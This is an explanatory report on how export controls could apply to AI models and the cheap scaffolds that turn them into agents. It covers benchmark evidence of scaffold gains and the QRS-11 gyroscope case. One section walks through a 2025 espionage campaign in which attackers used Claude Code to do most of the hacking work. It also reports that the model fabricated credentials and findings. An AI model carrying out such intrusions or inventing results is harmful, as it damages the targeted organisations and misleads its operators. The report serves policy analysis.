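# Export controls and AI models that cheap scaffolding turns into agents

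## Models, scaffolds and the parts of an export control

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical information leave a country. States first wrote them for arms and the materials and machines used to make arms, and have recently begun applying them to artificial intelligence (AI). They fit AI awkwardly because the export may be fairly harmless and become dangerous only after the buyer adds something cheap, a problem export officials know from other trades.

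In AI, the exported item is a trained model, a system that uses a very large set of learned numbers, its weights, to turn inputs into outputs. A language model by itself only takes in text and returns text. If someone asks it how to find the weak machines on a company's network, it can write an answer, but a person has to do the work. A short program can be added that runs the commands the model writes, feeds the results back as new input, and repeats. The weights are unchanged, but the combination can scan the network, read the results and continue for hours without anyone typing. The program is a scaffold (engineers also say harness or wrapper), and the model and scaffold together make an agent. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about these systems, defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

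### The agent loop

Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, is a good example because OpenAI publishes the agent's code and one of its engineers has explained how it runs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a single user request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces a piece of software.

Before the model receives anything, the scaffold builds a long prompt. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of tools with a description of each (one runs commands on the computer, another records a plan and updates it), the permissions in force, the working folder and, last, the user's sentence. The model replies with some reasoning and a request, in a fixed format, to run a command that prints the README. The model cannot run commands itself, so the scaffold runs this one, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the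 whole prompt back. With the file's contents now in its input, the model requests the next step, perhaps an edit. This loop continues until the model returns an ordinary message to the user instead of another tool request.

One turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Each pass resends everything that came before, so the prompt grows towards the context window, the most text a model can handle at once. When the prompt exceeds a set length, Codex replaces the history with a compressed version and continues. The model keeps nothing between passes, so whatever the agent "remembers" of the job is text that the scaffold stored.

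ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How OpenAI Codex Works* assigns the reasoning to the model and everything else to the harness. The model chooses what to try first, interprets error messages and determines whether the job is finished. Running it in a loop gives it a chance to correct its mistakes, but a model that misreads error messages will mostly keep making the same ones. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, quotes guidance from the AI company Anthropic that tool results give the agent "ground truth" at each step, so it can check its progress against something other than its own guesses. Researchers have measured the gain from a scaffold by running the same model with and without one.

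The scaffold can also limit what an agent does. Anthropic recommends stopping conditions, such as a cap on the number of passes. Codex runs its own command tool in a sandbox that limits which files and network connections a command can reach, but Bolin notes that tools a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Anyone who writes a different scaffold can leave out all of these limits, so a model's behaviour in its maker's product is a poor guide to its behaviour in someone else's.

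Writing a different scaffold is easy. In a walkthrough of the Codex code, Shi compares the real program with a toy agent of a few lines that calls the model, runs a tool if the reply contains a tool request, and repeats. The real program is far longer, but nobody needs to write it again because OpenAI's is free to download. The newsletter writer rickhigh reports that SpaceXAI and DeepSeek have also put theirs on the code-sharing site GitHub under open licences. A scaffold is also not limited to one model. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) points out that Codex can work with any model served through a compatible interface, including one that OpenAI has never seen.

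### What a dual-use control consists of

Dual-use items are designed for civilian purposes but can also help someone develop, make or use weapons. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) write that export controls on these items traditionally apply to every recipient, whereas a sanction aims to change the behaviour of one target. Four groups of supplier states agree on what to control: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975), the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons (1985), the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and related dual-use goods (1996). All four work by consensus and have no legal force, so each member writes the agreed lists into national law.

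In the United States that law is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. According to BIS's *Part 732*, five facts determine an exporter's duties: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The exporter can check the first two mechanically. For example, oil prospectors use gravity meters, which can also help a missile or submarine navigate. An exporter of one finds it on the control list, where each entry describes an item by technical parameters, so the entry covers only instruments above a stated precision. The entry also gives the reasons for control, which for gravity meters are national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The exporter then looks up the destination on a chart of countries against reasons. A cross in the relevant cell means the shipment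 needs a licence, unless a written exception applies. Goods that fall under the regulations but match no entry are classed as EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence.

An export can take place entirely within the United States. Under BIS's *Part 734*, an engineer in Ohio who lets a visiting Brazilian colleague read controlled drawings has exported them to Brazil, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule covers technical information and source code (the human-readable text of a program), and a conversation is enough to trigger it. SLAC's *Deemed Export* page, written for staff at the Californian physics laboratory, also includes hands-on training with controlled equipment.

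Whether a general-purpose model matches any existing list entry is unsettled. Kolja Brockmann, also at SIPRI, says a model could count as software or as technology, but the general clauses for both cover only things closely tied to a particular controlled item. That might include a model trained on one weapon's sensor data, but probably not one that writes both poems and Python. Brockmann suggests new entries for specific sensitive kinds of AI, such as facial recognition. Adding them at Wassenaar would be slow at best because Russia has been vetoing additions to the lists, according to Bromley and Maletta. Several governments have added quantum computers to their national lists instead.

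### Rules for parts, uses and users

Lists deal badly with ingredients, so export law has grown other kinds of rule around them.

A component rule determines when a part is controlled, either alone or inside a larger product. Under one American rule, a machine built abroad falls under American law when it moves on to another country if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. The threshold drops to 10 percent for the most restricted destinations, and some sensitive parts have no minimum at all. Elsewhere in the EAR, BIS defines a component as something useful only together with a finished item, like a car's engine or battery. By that definition the scaffold is the component, because it does nothing without a model, while a model can answer questions on its own. The value test is also poorly suited to agents, because one made from a free model and a free scaffold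 has no price from which to calculate a percentage.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. The same microprocessor may need a licence for a military radar but not for a cash register. A catch-all clause is an end-use control that also covers items on no control list, so ordinary steel tube needs a licence once the seller knows that it is going into a missile. The American clause for missiles, in the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, covers any item under the EAR if the exporter knows it will help build or run a rocket or drone with a range of 300 kilometres or more in a listed country. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, explains that a high probability is enough to count as knowledge, that deliberate ignorance counts too, and that an exporter who notices warning signs has to resolve them before shipping.

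End-user controls depend on who the buyer is. Laboratory equipment that anyone else could order may need a licence if the customer is on the Entity List, the American register of restricted organisations. CSET's example is Cambricon, a Chinese chip firm that BIS listed for allegedly seeking American goods to support China's military modernisation.

When the government knows something that the seller does not, BIS can send an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that a named transaction or item needs a licence. A pump maker may learn this way that its customer supplies a missile factory. BIS can also give the notice orally and send the letter within two working days, and it requires the company to halt a shipment already on its way.

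The public-domain exclusion limits all of these. Published technology and software mostly fall outside the regulations, so a repair manual that any library will lend can go to any country. Posting something on an open website, with no limits on passing it on, counts as publishing. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, fits that description, and so does the Codex scaffold.

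### Four places to attach a rule

If a danger arises only when an expensive part is combined with a cheap one, a government can regulate the expensive part, the cheap part, the combination, or the user.

When Wassenaar members sell off old weapons, they control the expensive part. Best practices reprinted by the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) keep demilitarised equipment under nearly the same controls as new equipment if someone could re-militarise it. A tank with a disabled gun still has most of its parts, and a workshop could restore the gun. The equivalent for AI is to control a model's weights however harmless the model seems without a scaffold.

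Controlling the cheap part has a precedent in American law on home-made guns. The expensive part there is a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool, which factories everywhere need, so the rule controls the file instead. Under Part 734, a file for a firearm's frame stays under control even after someone has posted it on the internet, provided it is ready to go straight into the machine. This works in principle because such a file has only one use. A scaffold has many, since the same code that runs a loop to fix bugs in a README can run one to probe a network. A control on scaffolds would have to identify a dangerous feature that ordinary ones lack, and it isn't obvious that there is one.

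For AI, a rule on the assembled product would cover an agent sold ready to run. It is the easiest rule to justify, because the danger is obvious, and the easiest to get around, because the buyer can import two uncontrolled parts and join them at home. Such a rule works only where assembly takes skill that the buyer lacks.

The remaining part of an export control is the user. Catch-all clauses, the Entity List and is-informed letters all fall under this part, as does a less familiar American rule that forbids "U.S. persons", including companies, from supporting weapons-of-mass-destruction programmes anywhere in the world. CSET stresses that this last rule applies even when the software involved is foreign or open source, because it restricts what a person does rather than the item. It is one of the few rules discussed here that still apply after software is published.

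The choice of which parts to control depends on what each costs to make, who can make it, whether an official could see it in transit, and whether the recipient can copy it. Wassenaar's criteria for listing an item are similar and include whether it is available outside the member states, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether anyone can write a clear and objective specification of it. In the Oxford thesis *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, Evans (2009) argues that states cooperating on technology controls have always assumed that they can identify the target, control the transfer and define the item.

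| | Precision sensor | Weights of a leading model | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | High | Very high | Low, or nothing |
| Who can make it | A few specialist firms | A few laboratories, in several countries | Any competent programmer |
| Visible in transit | Yes, in a crate at customs | Barely; it is a file transfer | Barely |
| Can the recipient copy it? | No | Yes, almost free | Yes, free |

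Every row of the table favours a rule on the sensor, which is the costly part, and none favours a rule on the scaffold. Weights are harder because the rows give mixed results. Their cost and scarcity make them the natural thing to control, but customs officers will never see them, and a single leaked or published copy can be duplicated any number of times. Brockmann notes that authorities have to look for such intangible transfers with audits and digital forensics, and that some of the companies and researchers involved may not realise they are exporters. A rule on weights therefore has to take effect before they are released.

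Enforcing rules about users depends a good deal on whether the developer keeps the weights. If customers reach the model over the internet, the developer holds their accounts and can examine what they do. Once people run the model on their own machines, nobody can oversee them in this way. The rules still apply to Americans and American goods, but according to CSET they miss foreigners abroad working with foreign-made items, and anyone who unknowingly helps a weapons programme and has had no warning from BIS.

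## What scaffolding adds to a model: experiments and a 2025 espionage campaign

A licensing officer who looks only at the model will misjudge it if a free program, called a scaffold, can greatly increase what the model can do. Researchers have been measuring the gains from scaffolds since 2023. Early results showed very large gains, but recent ones are more mixed, partly because developers now train models to work as agents, which leaves less for the scaffold to add.

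### Gains counted in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training. These included scaffolds, prompting methods, tools such as web browsers, ways of picking the best of many answers, and better data for fine-tuning (a short extra round of training). Each technique had its own test, which made the gains hard to compare, so they converted every gain into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the computation used in training to get the same improvement.

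To calculate the gain, researchers record the score, p, of a model trained with an amount of computation C, then add the technique and record the new score, p\*. They then estimate C′, the computation needed to train a model of the same family that scores p\* without the technique. The gain is C′/C, so a technique that lifts a model to the level of one trained with five times the computation has a gain of 5.

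One of the scaffolds they reviewed, LATS, has the model try several courses of action, test the code it has written and go back when an attempt fails. On a set of short programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 running in LATS beat the larger GPT-4, which had only a prompt with a few examples. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much computation to train, so LATS improved results on those problems more than a tenfold increase in training computation did. LATS needed no extra training but used about 80 times as much computation per problem, which would still cost a single user little.

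Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. When a technique needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, and 0.01 percent of that is $5,000.

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, worked from other people's published results, and have little confidence in any single estimate. Each gain also applies to only one kind of test. On arithmetic and factual questions, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, outscored a model trained with 20 times the computation. It got no better at translation, even though it could call a translation system. More training would probably have helped with all of these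 tasks. Many agents, probably including the ones export officials would most like to have measured, have no figure at all. For example, a model without a scaffold cannot operate laboratory equipment, so it has no score to improve on.

Even a rough factor of 10 is a problem for a rule based on training computation, such as the 2025 American control, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations. On tasks where the gain holds, a scaffolded model trained with a tenth of that computation would match an unscaffolded one at the threshold and stay outside the rule. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the level of capability known to be hazardous, to leave room for later enhancements.

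### The SWE-agent experiment

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) compared the same model with and without a scaffold on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real software problems from 12 Python projects. A repair counts only if the code then passes a set of tests. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31 percent of the problems when it was given each one with some files picked out by a search program and had to produce a repair in one go. Inside the paper's scaffold, also called SWE-agent, it solved 12.47 percent.

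On a smaller set of 300 problems, they also tried a plain loop in which the model typed commands into an ordinary shell, the text window programmers use to run a computer. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67 percent of these problems in one go, 11 percent with the plain loop and 18 percent with SWE-agent. The plain loop therefore accounted for a little over half of the improvement.

The remaining 7 points came from careful design. SWE-agent shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time. Its editing command checks the syntax of each change and discards broken ones, and without that command the score fell from 18 percent to 10.3 percent. The model scored worse with a search tool that showed matches one by one, as a text editor does, than with no search tool at all. It tended to go through every match until it ran out of money or space. Designing a good scaffold took some skill in 2024, but the team published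 the code.

The scaffold also needed a good enough model. SWE-agent, designed around GPT-4 Turbo, raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 3.79 to 10.46 percent. Yang and colleagues tried the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder too, and found that they performed poorly as agents. Llama 3 could process only about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) at a time, too few for a long task. In early 2024, then, adding a scaffold to those open-weight models would have caused little concern.

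### Simple and elaborate scaffolds since 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks the gap between the strongest model in a minimal loop and the best agent that anyone had built by the same date. The best agents, which used elaborate scaffolds, were furthest ahead in late 2024, when the scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40 percent. Historically, a new model in the minimal loop did not match the best agent built on the previous generation, so a good scaffold improved results more than a new model did. The gap has since shown signs of closing. AISI is unsure whether scaffolds are adding less, the benchmark is close to its ceiling, or scaffold writers have not caught up with the newest models.

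METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tested two commercial scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, against its own general-purpose ones in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It measured the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct, a bare agent loop, in 50.7 percent of the samples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

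METR lists reasons why its tests may have understated what the commercial products can do. METR's versions of the products had some flaws, and the products' makers design them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although no user was there to respond. METR ruled out a shortage of tokens as an explanation, because giving Claude Code four times the token budget barely changed its time horizon.

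Other comparisons from 2026 disagree about how much the scaffold matters. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores and finds that they vary widely between scaffolds for an old model but only slightly for newer models. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also reports small differences in success. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites very large differences in tests at Princeton, and *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study by Starace, who registered the plan in advance and still found a big effect.

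| Model held fixed | Test | Difference between scaffolds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SWE-bench | 23.2% to 38.8% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | SWE-bench | 73.2% to 77.6% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Short version of SWE-bench | 34% to 68% | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
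| GPT-5 | Short version of SWE-bench | 12% to 46% | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| Each of two models | Coding tasks | 0 to 8 points | *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* |
| Each of five models | GAIA, a test for general assistants | Up to 28 points | *Mingbird* |

The Princeton gaps don't contradict METR's result, because they come from comparing SWE-agent, which was built for software repair, with a generalist scaffold meant for any task. A poor match between scaffold and task can halve a model's score. This is a serious problem for testers, who may underestimate the model, but a smaller one for people who want to use it for harm, because they can try several free scaffolds and keep the best. The relevant comparison for export controls is between a simple scaffold that suits the task and the best one available, and for recent models on software work that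 difference is mostly small.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) tested many pairings of models and scaffolds and found that the choice of scaffold can also change which model performs best. A control-list entry that defined models by a test score would therefore have to name the scaffold too. Otherwise, two laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether it needed a licence.

AISI's work on hacking is the best evidence that refining a scaffold still improves results. Its staff spent two weeks giving one leading model's scaffold better instructions and wider access to tools, which raised the model's success rate on their cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25 percent success rate with about 13 percent of the tokens needed by a scaffold without these improvements. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found an even larger difference in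 token use, with some harnesses using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. A better scaffold may now do more to make attacks cheaper than to make new ones possible.

### How much of the agent is in the weights

Running different models in the same simple loop gives an idea of how much the models themselves contribute. The usual choice is mini-SWE-agent, a successor to SWE-agent of about 100 lines of code, which gives the model only a shell. SWE-bench now has a separate leaderboard for it, for comparing models directly. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, two models from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8 percent and 76.8 percent in this loop. The loop did not improve in between, so the 24-point gain came from the model.

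*RIFT* (2026), a November test in which agents reconstruct interactive worlds in physics simulators, includes the same kind of trial with current models. Using identical tools in mini-SWE-agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.49, well ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 25.37 and GLM 5.3 Flash at 22.42. No model's performance collapsed without its usual harness.

Developers trained the GPT-4 generation mainly to chat, and scaffolds had to make up for it. The survey's best result for GPT-4o came from Agentless, a scaffold that deliberately gives the model little freedom. Laboratories have since trained models directly on long programming jobs with tools, so the skills that SWE-agent's designers built into an interface, such as not reading every search result, are now at least partly in the weights.

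Nobody has measured how much capability has moved from scaffolds into models. AISI and the security firm Irregular gave models far more tokens than testers normally allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older models did. AISI could not separate the scaffold's contribution to this improvement from the model's. But models running in the same type of scaffold gained different amounts, so the ability to keep going seems to depend on the model.

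Some parts of a scaffold still matter, at least for smaller or cheaper models. *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026) describes an ablation, an experiment that removes one part at a time to measure its effect. Without the controller, the part that may order the steps and track progress, Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash fell from 68.84 to 55.48 on a test called NewtonBench. Removing memory and context management lowered its score by only about 2 points, and Qwen-Flash, a Chinese model, lost about 5 points without its controller. Both of these smaller drops could be chance. *Beyond the Model* (2026), which tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models, found that scaffolds help mainly by structuring tool use and controlling exploration.

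All these recent studies compare one scaffold with another. None of them measures what a 2026 model can do with no loop at all, which for most agent tasks must be very little. So the first hundred lines of scaffold are still essential, and they take almost no effort to write. The thousands of lines that come after now add less than they used to. This further weakens the case for controlling scaffolds and makes controlling the weights more important.

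Cheap scaffolding also makes a model's danger easier to discover before export. If a simple loop brings out most of a model's ability, an official can get a fair idea of the risk by testing the model in one, provided the test runs for long enough. AISI solved about 8 percent of its tasks only by raising the token limit from 10 million to 50 million, and it warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10. Any legal duty to test models with scaffolds would therefore need to address test budgets.

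### OpenClaw

Scaffolds have been readily available since at least 2023. AutoGPT, a program that had GPT-4 write itself a list of sub-tasks and carry them out, was the top trending project on GitHub in April of that year. People found it more impressive than useful. Davidson and colleagues mention a 2023 test in which agents could search a computer for a password but failed at harder tasks, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet.

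OpenClaw, the best-known free agent framework of 2026, does roughly what AutoGPT promised. Users message it on WhatsApp or Telegram, and it manages a calendar, sorts email, browses the web or runs programs. The technical publisher O'Reilly describes it as a weekend project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. He built the prototype in one hour, according to Roytburg's *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (2026). The first code appeared in public on 25 November 2025. By 15 February 2026, the project had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks (Willison, 2026).

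Many of the people who starred OpenClaw may never have run it, and nobody has shown that it makes a model perform better than a plain loop does. But it does show how little it takes to turn a model into an agent. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, its licence lets anyone copy and change it, and it works with Claude, OpenAI's models or DeepSeek's. Chinese developers soon adapted it to domestic models and messaging services, and Tencent and Z.ai announced products based on it. A version released in August 2026 made installation easier still, but its sandbox was off by default.

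An American export control on OpenClaw would have been imposed too late and by the wrong country, since the code is already public and its author is Austrian.

### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

The experiments measure test scores. The best-known case of a capable group building a scaffold for a hostile purpose is an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

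The group relied mostly on widely available tools. It built its own framework around Claude Code, a commercial product that already contains a loop and tools. The framework called on security programs, overwhelmingly open-source, of the kind professionals use to test a client's defences. A public standard, the Model Context Protocol, connected these programs to the model. The code the group had to write was mostly for integration. It divided the work into pieces, tracked each operation and collected the results. Anthropic concludes that capabilities like these increasingly come from combining commodity parts rather than from technical invention.

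The model did most of the routine work of surveying networks, looking for weaknesses, sorting stolen data and documenting progress. Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work without human help. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from surveying a network to breaking into it. In a shorter account, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, the model worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing what it had found.

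The model also made things up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders had trouble checking Anthropic's claims. Threat reports normally include technical traces that other organisations can look for on their networks, but The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes several security specialists who complained that this one had none. Publishing them was possible, since the security firm Volexity had done so a month earlier in a report on another group that it believed was using language models. Anthropic's report also did not name the open-source tools. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender made a similar complaint in the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate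 cyber attacks*. Anthropic did not explain how it had identified the group, and The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who objected to "accusations made without evidence".

Some critics also questioned Anthropic's motive. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that the company was scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had its own interest in open models. LeCun's charge is hard to assess, and it doesn't bear on whether the attack took place.

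The figure of 80 to 90 percent is the weakest part of the account. Anthropic says it based the figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it publishes no count, and only Anthropic has the records. Within a day, it also had to correct a related claim that the model had made thousands of requests per second. The model had made thousands of requests, often several per second. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, calls the operation "a hybrid model" and says that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. If she is right, the model added less than Anthropic believes, and keeping it from the group would have achieved less too. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and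 New York University, thought the attacks were trivial but found the orchestration alarming. The campaign shows that a well-resourced group thought it worth building scaffolding around the model, but no one ran the same campaign without the model, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

Anthropic could intervene only because the model ran on its own servers. Over ten days, it closed the group's accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations. Its rules on customers, which already prohibited sales in some places, had not kept the group out. In the month of the attack, Anthropic announced stricter terms to make these prohibitions harder to evade.

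The security researcher known as The Grugq wondered why Chinese hackers had to use an American model if China was doing so well in AI. The most likely reason is that Claude was better in September 2025. But AISI's report that December put open models only four to eight months behind closed ones. This suggests that by the summer of 2026, a group with the same framework could have downloaded a model about as good as the one it had used, and no company could have cut off its access by closing an account.

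## The QRS-11 gyroscope: rules for controlled components inside larger products

An AI agent is assembled from parts, and a government that controls one part has to decide whether to control the whole product too. American officials faced that decision with airliners in the early 2000s. Boeing was exporting jets without arms licences even though they contained the QRS-11, a gyroscope chip on the American list of military items.

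The QRS-11 is a chip that measures how fast an object is turning. It was an inch across, weighed two ounces and sold for less than $2,000, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006). It helped guide the Maverick missile, and in airliners it was part of a backup instrument that shows the pilots an artificial horizon. FlightGlobal's *US State Department alleges violations concerning export of micro-electromechanical technology in airliners* reports that the technology began in commercial products and later moved into military ones.

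The State Department licenses arms exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are separate from the EAR and stricter. It keeps its own list of arms, the US Munitions List. In 1993 the department decided that the QRS-11 had "significant military utility" and belonged on that list. Between 2000 and 2003, Boeing exported 94 jets containing the QRS-11. Nineteen went to China, and US law forbids exporting listed arms there.

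### The see-through rule

Boeing maintained that the EAR applied and the jets needed no licence because an airliner is a civil product. The State Department relied on what lawyers call the see-through rule, under which officials look through the product to the parts inside it. Under the current wording of the department's *22 CFR Part 120*, an item on the munitions list stays under the arms regulations after someone builds it into an unlisted product, unless the regulations make a specific exception. A buyer's civilian purpose is not enough by itself to take an item out of the regulations.

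The rule applies however small or cheap the part is. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Early steps toward a streamlined export control system* explains that even the least significant ITAR item brings the whole product under the ITAR. Export Law Blog argued that it was absurd to require a licence for an aircraft costing $100 million or more because of a $2,000 part.

Boeing kept exporting after the State Department told it to stop, because its lawyers had advised that the department had no jurisdiction. In autumn 2003, two 737s could leave for China only after President Bush signed a waiver. The rules changed a few months later, but the case over the earlier exports continued. In 2006 Boeing paid $15 million, out of a possible $43 million, and accepted an outside compliance officer for two years. It also acknowledged that the State Department decides which technologies count as defence items.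 Learn Export Compliance's *Boeing, Goodrich, and L-3 Get 22 Million Dollars in QRS 11 Penalties* (2006) describes a related $7 million settlement with Goodrich and L-3. The State Department alleged that they had left important facts out of a request for a ruling on a product that contained the chip.

Boeing executives argued that an enemy who wanted the chip had easier ways to get one than buying a $60 million jet and taking apart its flight box. That is convincing for the jets but less so for spare units, which a buyer could take apart without losing an aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, an early draft of the charges also mentioned 27 spare units.

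### How the rule for the chip changed

In January 2004, after lobbying from the industry, the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2004) took sensors of this kind off the munitions list if they were an integral part of a standby instrument for civil aircraft, or were exported solely to go into one. Officials reviewed each request for the exemption and confirmed the result in writing. They considered whether anyone could remove the sensor undamaged and put it to significant military use, whether even a few stolen sensors would be a threat, and how strictly the Commerce Department would control the instrument afterwards.

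A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004) brought one version of the chip under Commerce Department control. Exporting a loose chip to a foreign instrument maker now required a Commerce licence for every country except Canada. A chip already inside an instrument or an aircraft was subject only to anti-terrorism controls, which affect few destinations. The State Department kept control of the technology for developing and producing the sensor.

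The exemption soon proved too narrow, because some aircraft used the same sensors in their main instruments. The State Department's *Amendment of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2007) extended it to those instruments, more than three years after the original exemption for backup instruments. Five months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expanded Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2007) also covered automatic flight controls.

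In 2011 the State Department proposed a similar relaxation for all embedded arms components. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2011), would have limited the see-through rule to cases where diversion was "a realistic and practical concern". According to JD Supra's summary, an exporter would not have needed an arms licence if removing the component destroyed it, or if removing it disabled the product and the component was worth less than 1 percent of the product's value. An industry advisory group asked for the same treatment for components shipped separately and installed in a product later. The department refused because it thought the risk of diversion was too great. The current ITAR still contains the see-through rule, with only specific exceptions.

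All these exemptions assume that removing a part from a product is difficult or costly. But if a product ships with a copy of a model's weights, a buyer can copy the file without destroying or disabling anything, so the 2011 conditions would never apply. Weights would also fail the test of whether a few diverted parts would be a threat, because a single copy can be duplicated any number of times. A manufacturer can make copying harder by encrypting the file or tying it to particular hardware, but the product still has to be able to read the weights to run.

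A see-through rule for weights would therefore be hard to relax the way officials relaxed it for the gyroscope. If a government put a widely used model on its munitions list, the rule would also require a licence for every product that shipped with a copy, including spelling checkers. A product that only calls the model over the internet would not need one, because it contains no weights.

### Shares of value

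For dual-use goods made abroad, the EAR normally uses the value test, with its limit of 25 percent, or 10 percent for destinations such as Iran. Lawyers call it the de minimis rule, because it exempts amounts too small to matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* leaves the arithmetic to the exporter, who has to keep a record of the method. The sum is:

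share = value of controlled American content ÷ value of the finished product

American content counts only if it would need a licence to go to the same destination by itself. Suppose a Swiss company sells a surveying instrument for $50,000. It contains an American sensor worth $9,000 and an American circuit board worth $2,000, both of which would need a licence for the buyer's country, and an American casing worth $6,000, which would not. The casing doesn't count, so the share is $11,000 ÷ $50,000, or 22 percent, and the company can therefore ship the instrument without considering the EAR.

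If competition forces the price down to $40,000, the same parts make up 27.5 percent of the value, and the unchanged instrument falls under the EAR, though it may still not need a licence. For a sale of the same instrument to Iran, the parts would exceed the 10 percent limit at either price.

A $2,000 chip in a $60 million jet accounts for about 0.003 percent of the price, so under the ordinary test the QRS-11 alone would not have brought the jet under the EAR. When BIS took over export control of the chip in 2004, it removed the minimum, so a foreign-made airliner with one of the standby instruments stayed under the EAR however little of its value was American. The QRS-11 is no longer on the list of goods with no minimum, but the list includes some chipmaking equipment and certain military parts bound for countries under an American arms embargo.

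The sum works even less well for an agent. Suppose a company in Singapore charges $10,000 a year for a program that looks for weaknesses in its clients' networks. The program uses an American model and a free scaffold from a public website. Suppose also that the model's weights are on the control list unless their developer has published them. The scaffold adds nothing to the sum because it is free, and as published software it is outside the EAR anyway. The result depends on how the company gets the model.

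| How the company gets the model | Controlled American content | Price of the product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents it; the weights stay on an American server | $0 | $10,000 | 0% |
| Buys a copy of the weights and ships it inside the product | $3,000 | $10,000 | 30% |
| Does the same, but adds a support contract to the price | $3,000 | $15,000 | 20% |
| Downloads an open-weight model | $0 | $10,000 | 0% |

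The first row is zero even if the company pays thousands of dollars to rent the model. According to a copy of the guidelines on the website CustomsMobile, a part counts as incorporated only if the product needs it to function, sales of the product customarily include it, and it travels with the product on re-export. A rented model meets the first condition but fails the third, because its weights never leave the server. In the second row, the American supplier would need its own licence to send the weights to Singapore. In the third row, the company could then escape the re-export rule by charging more.

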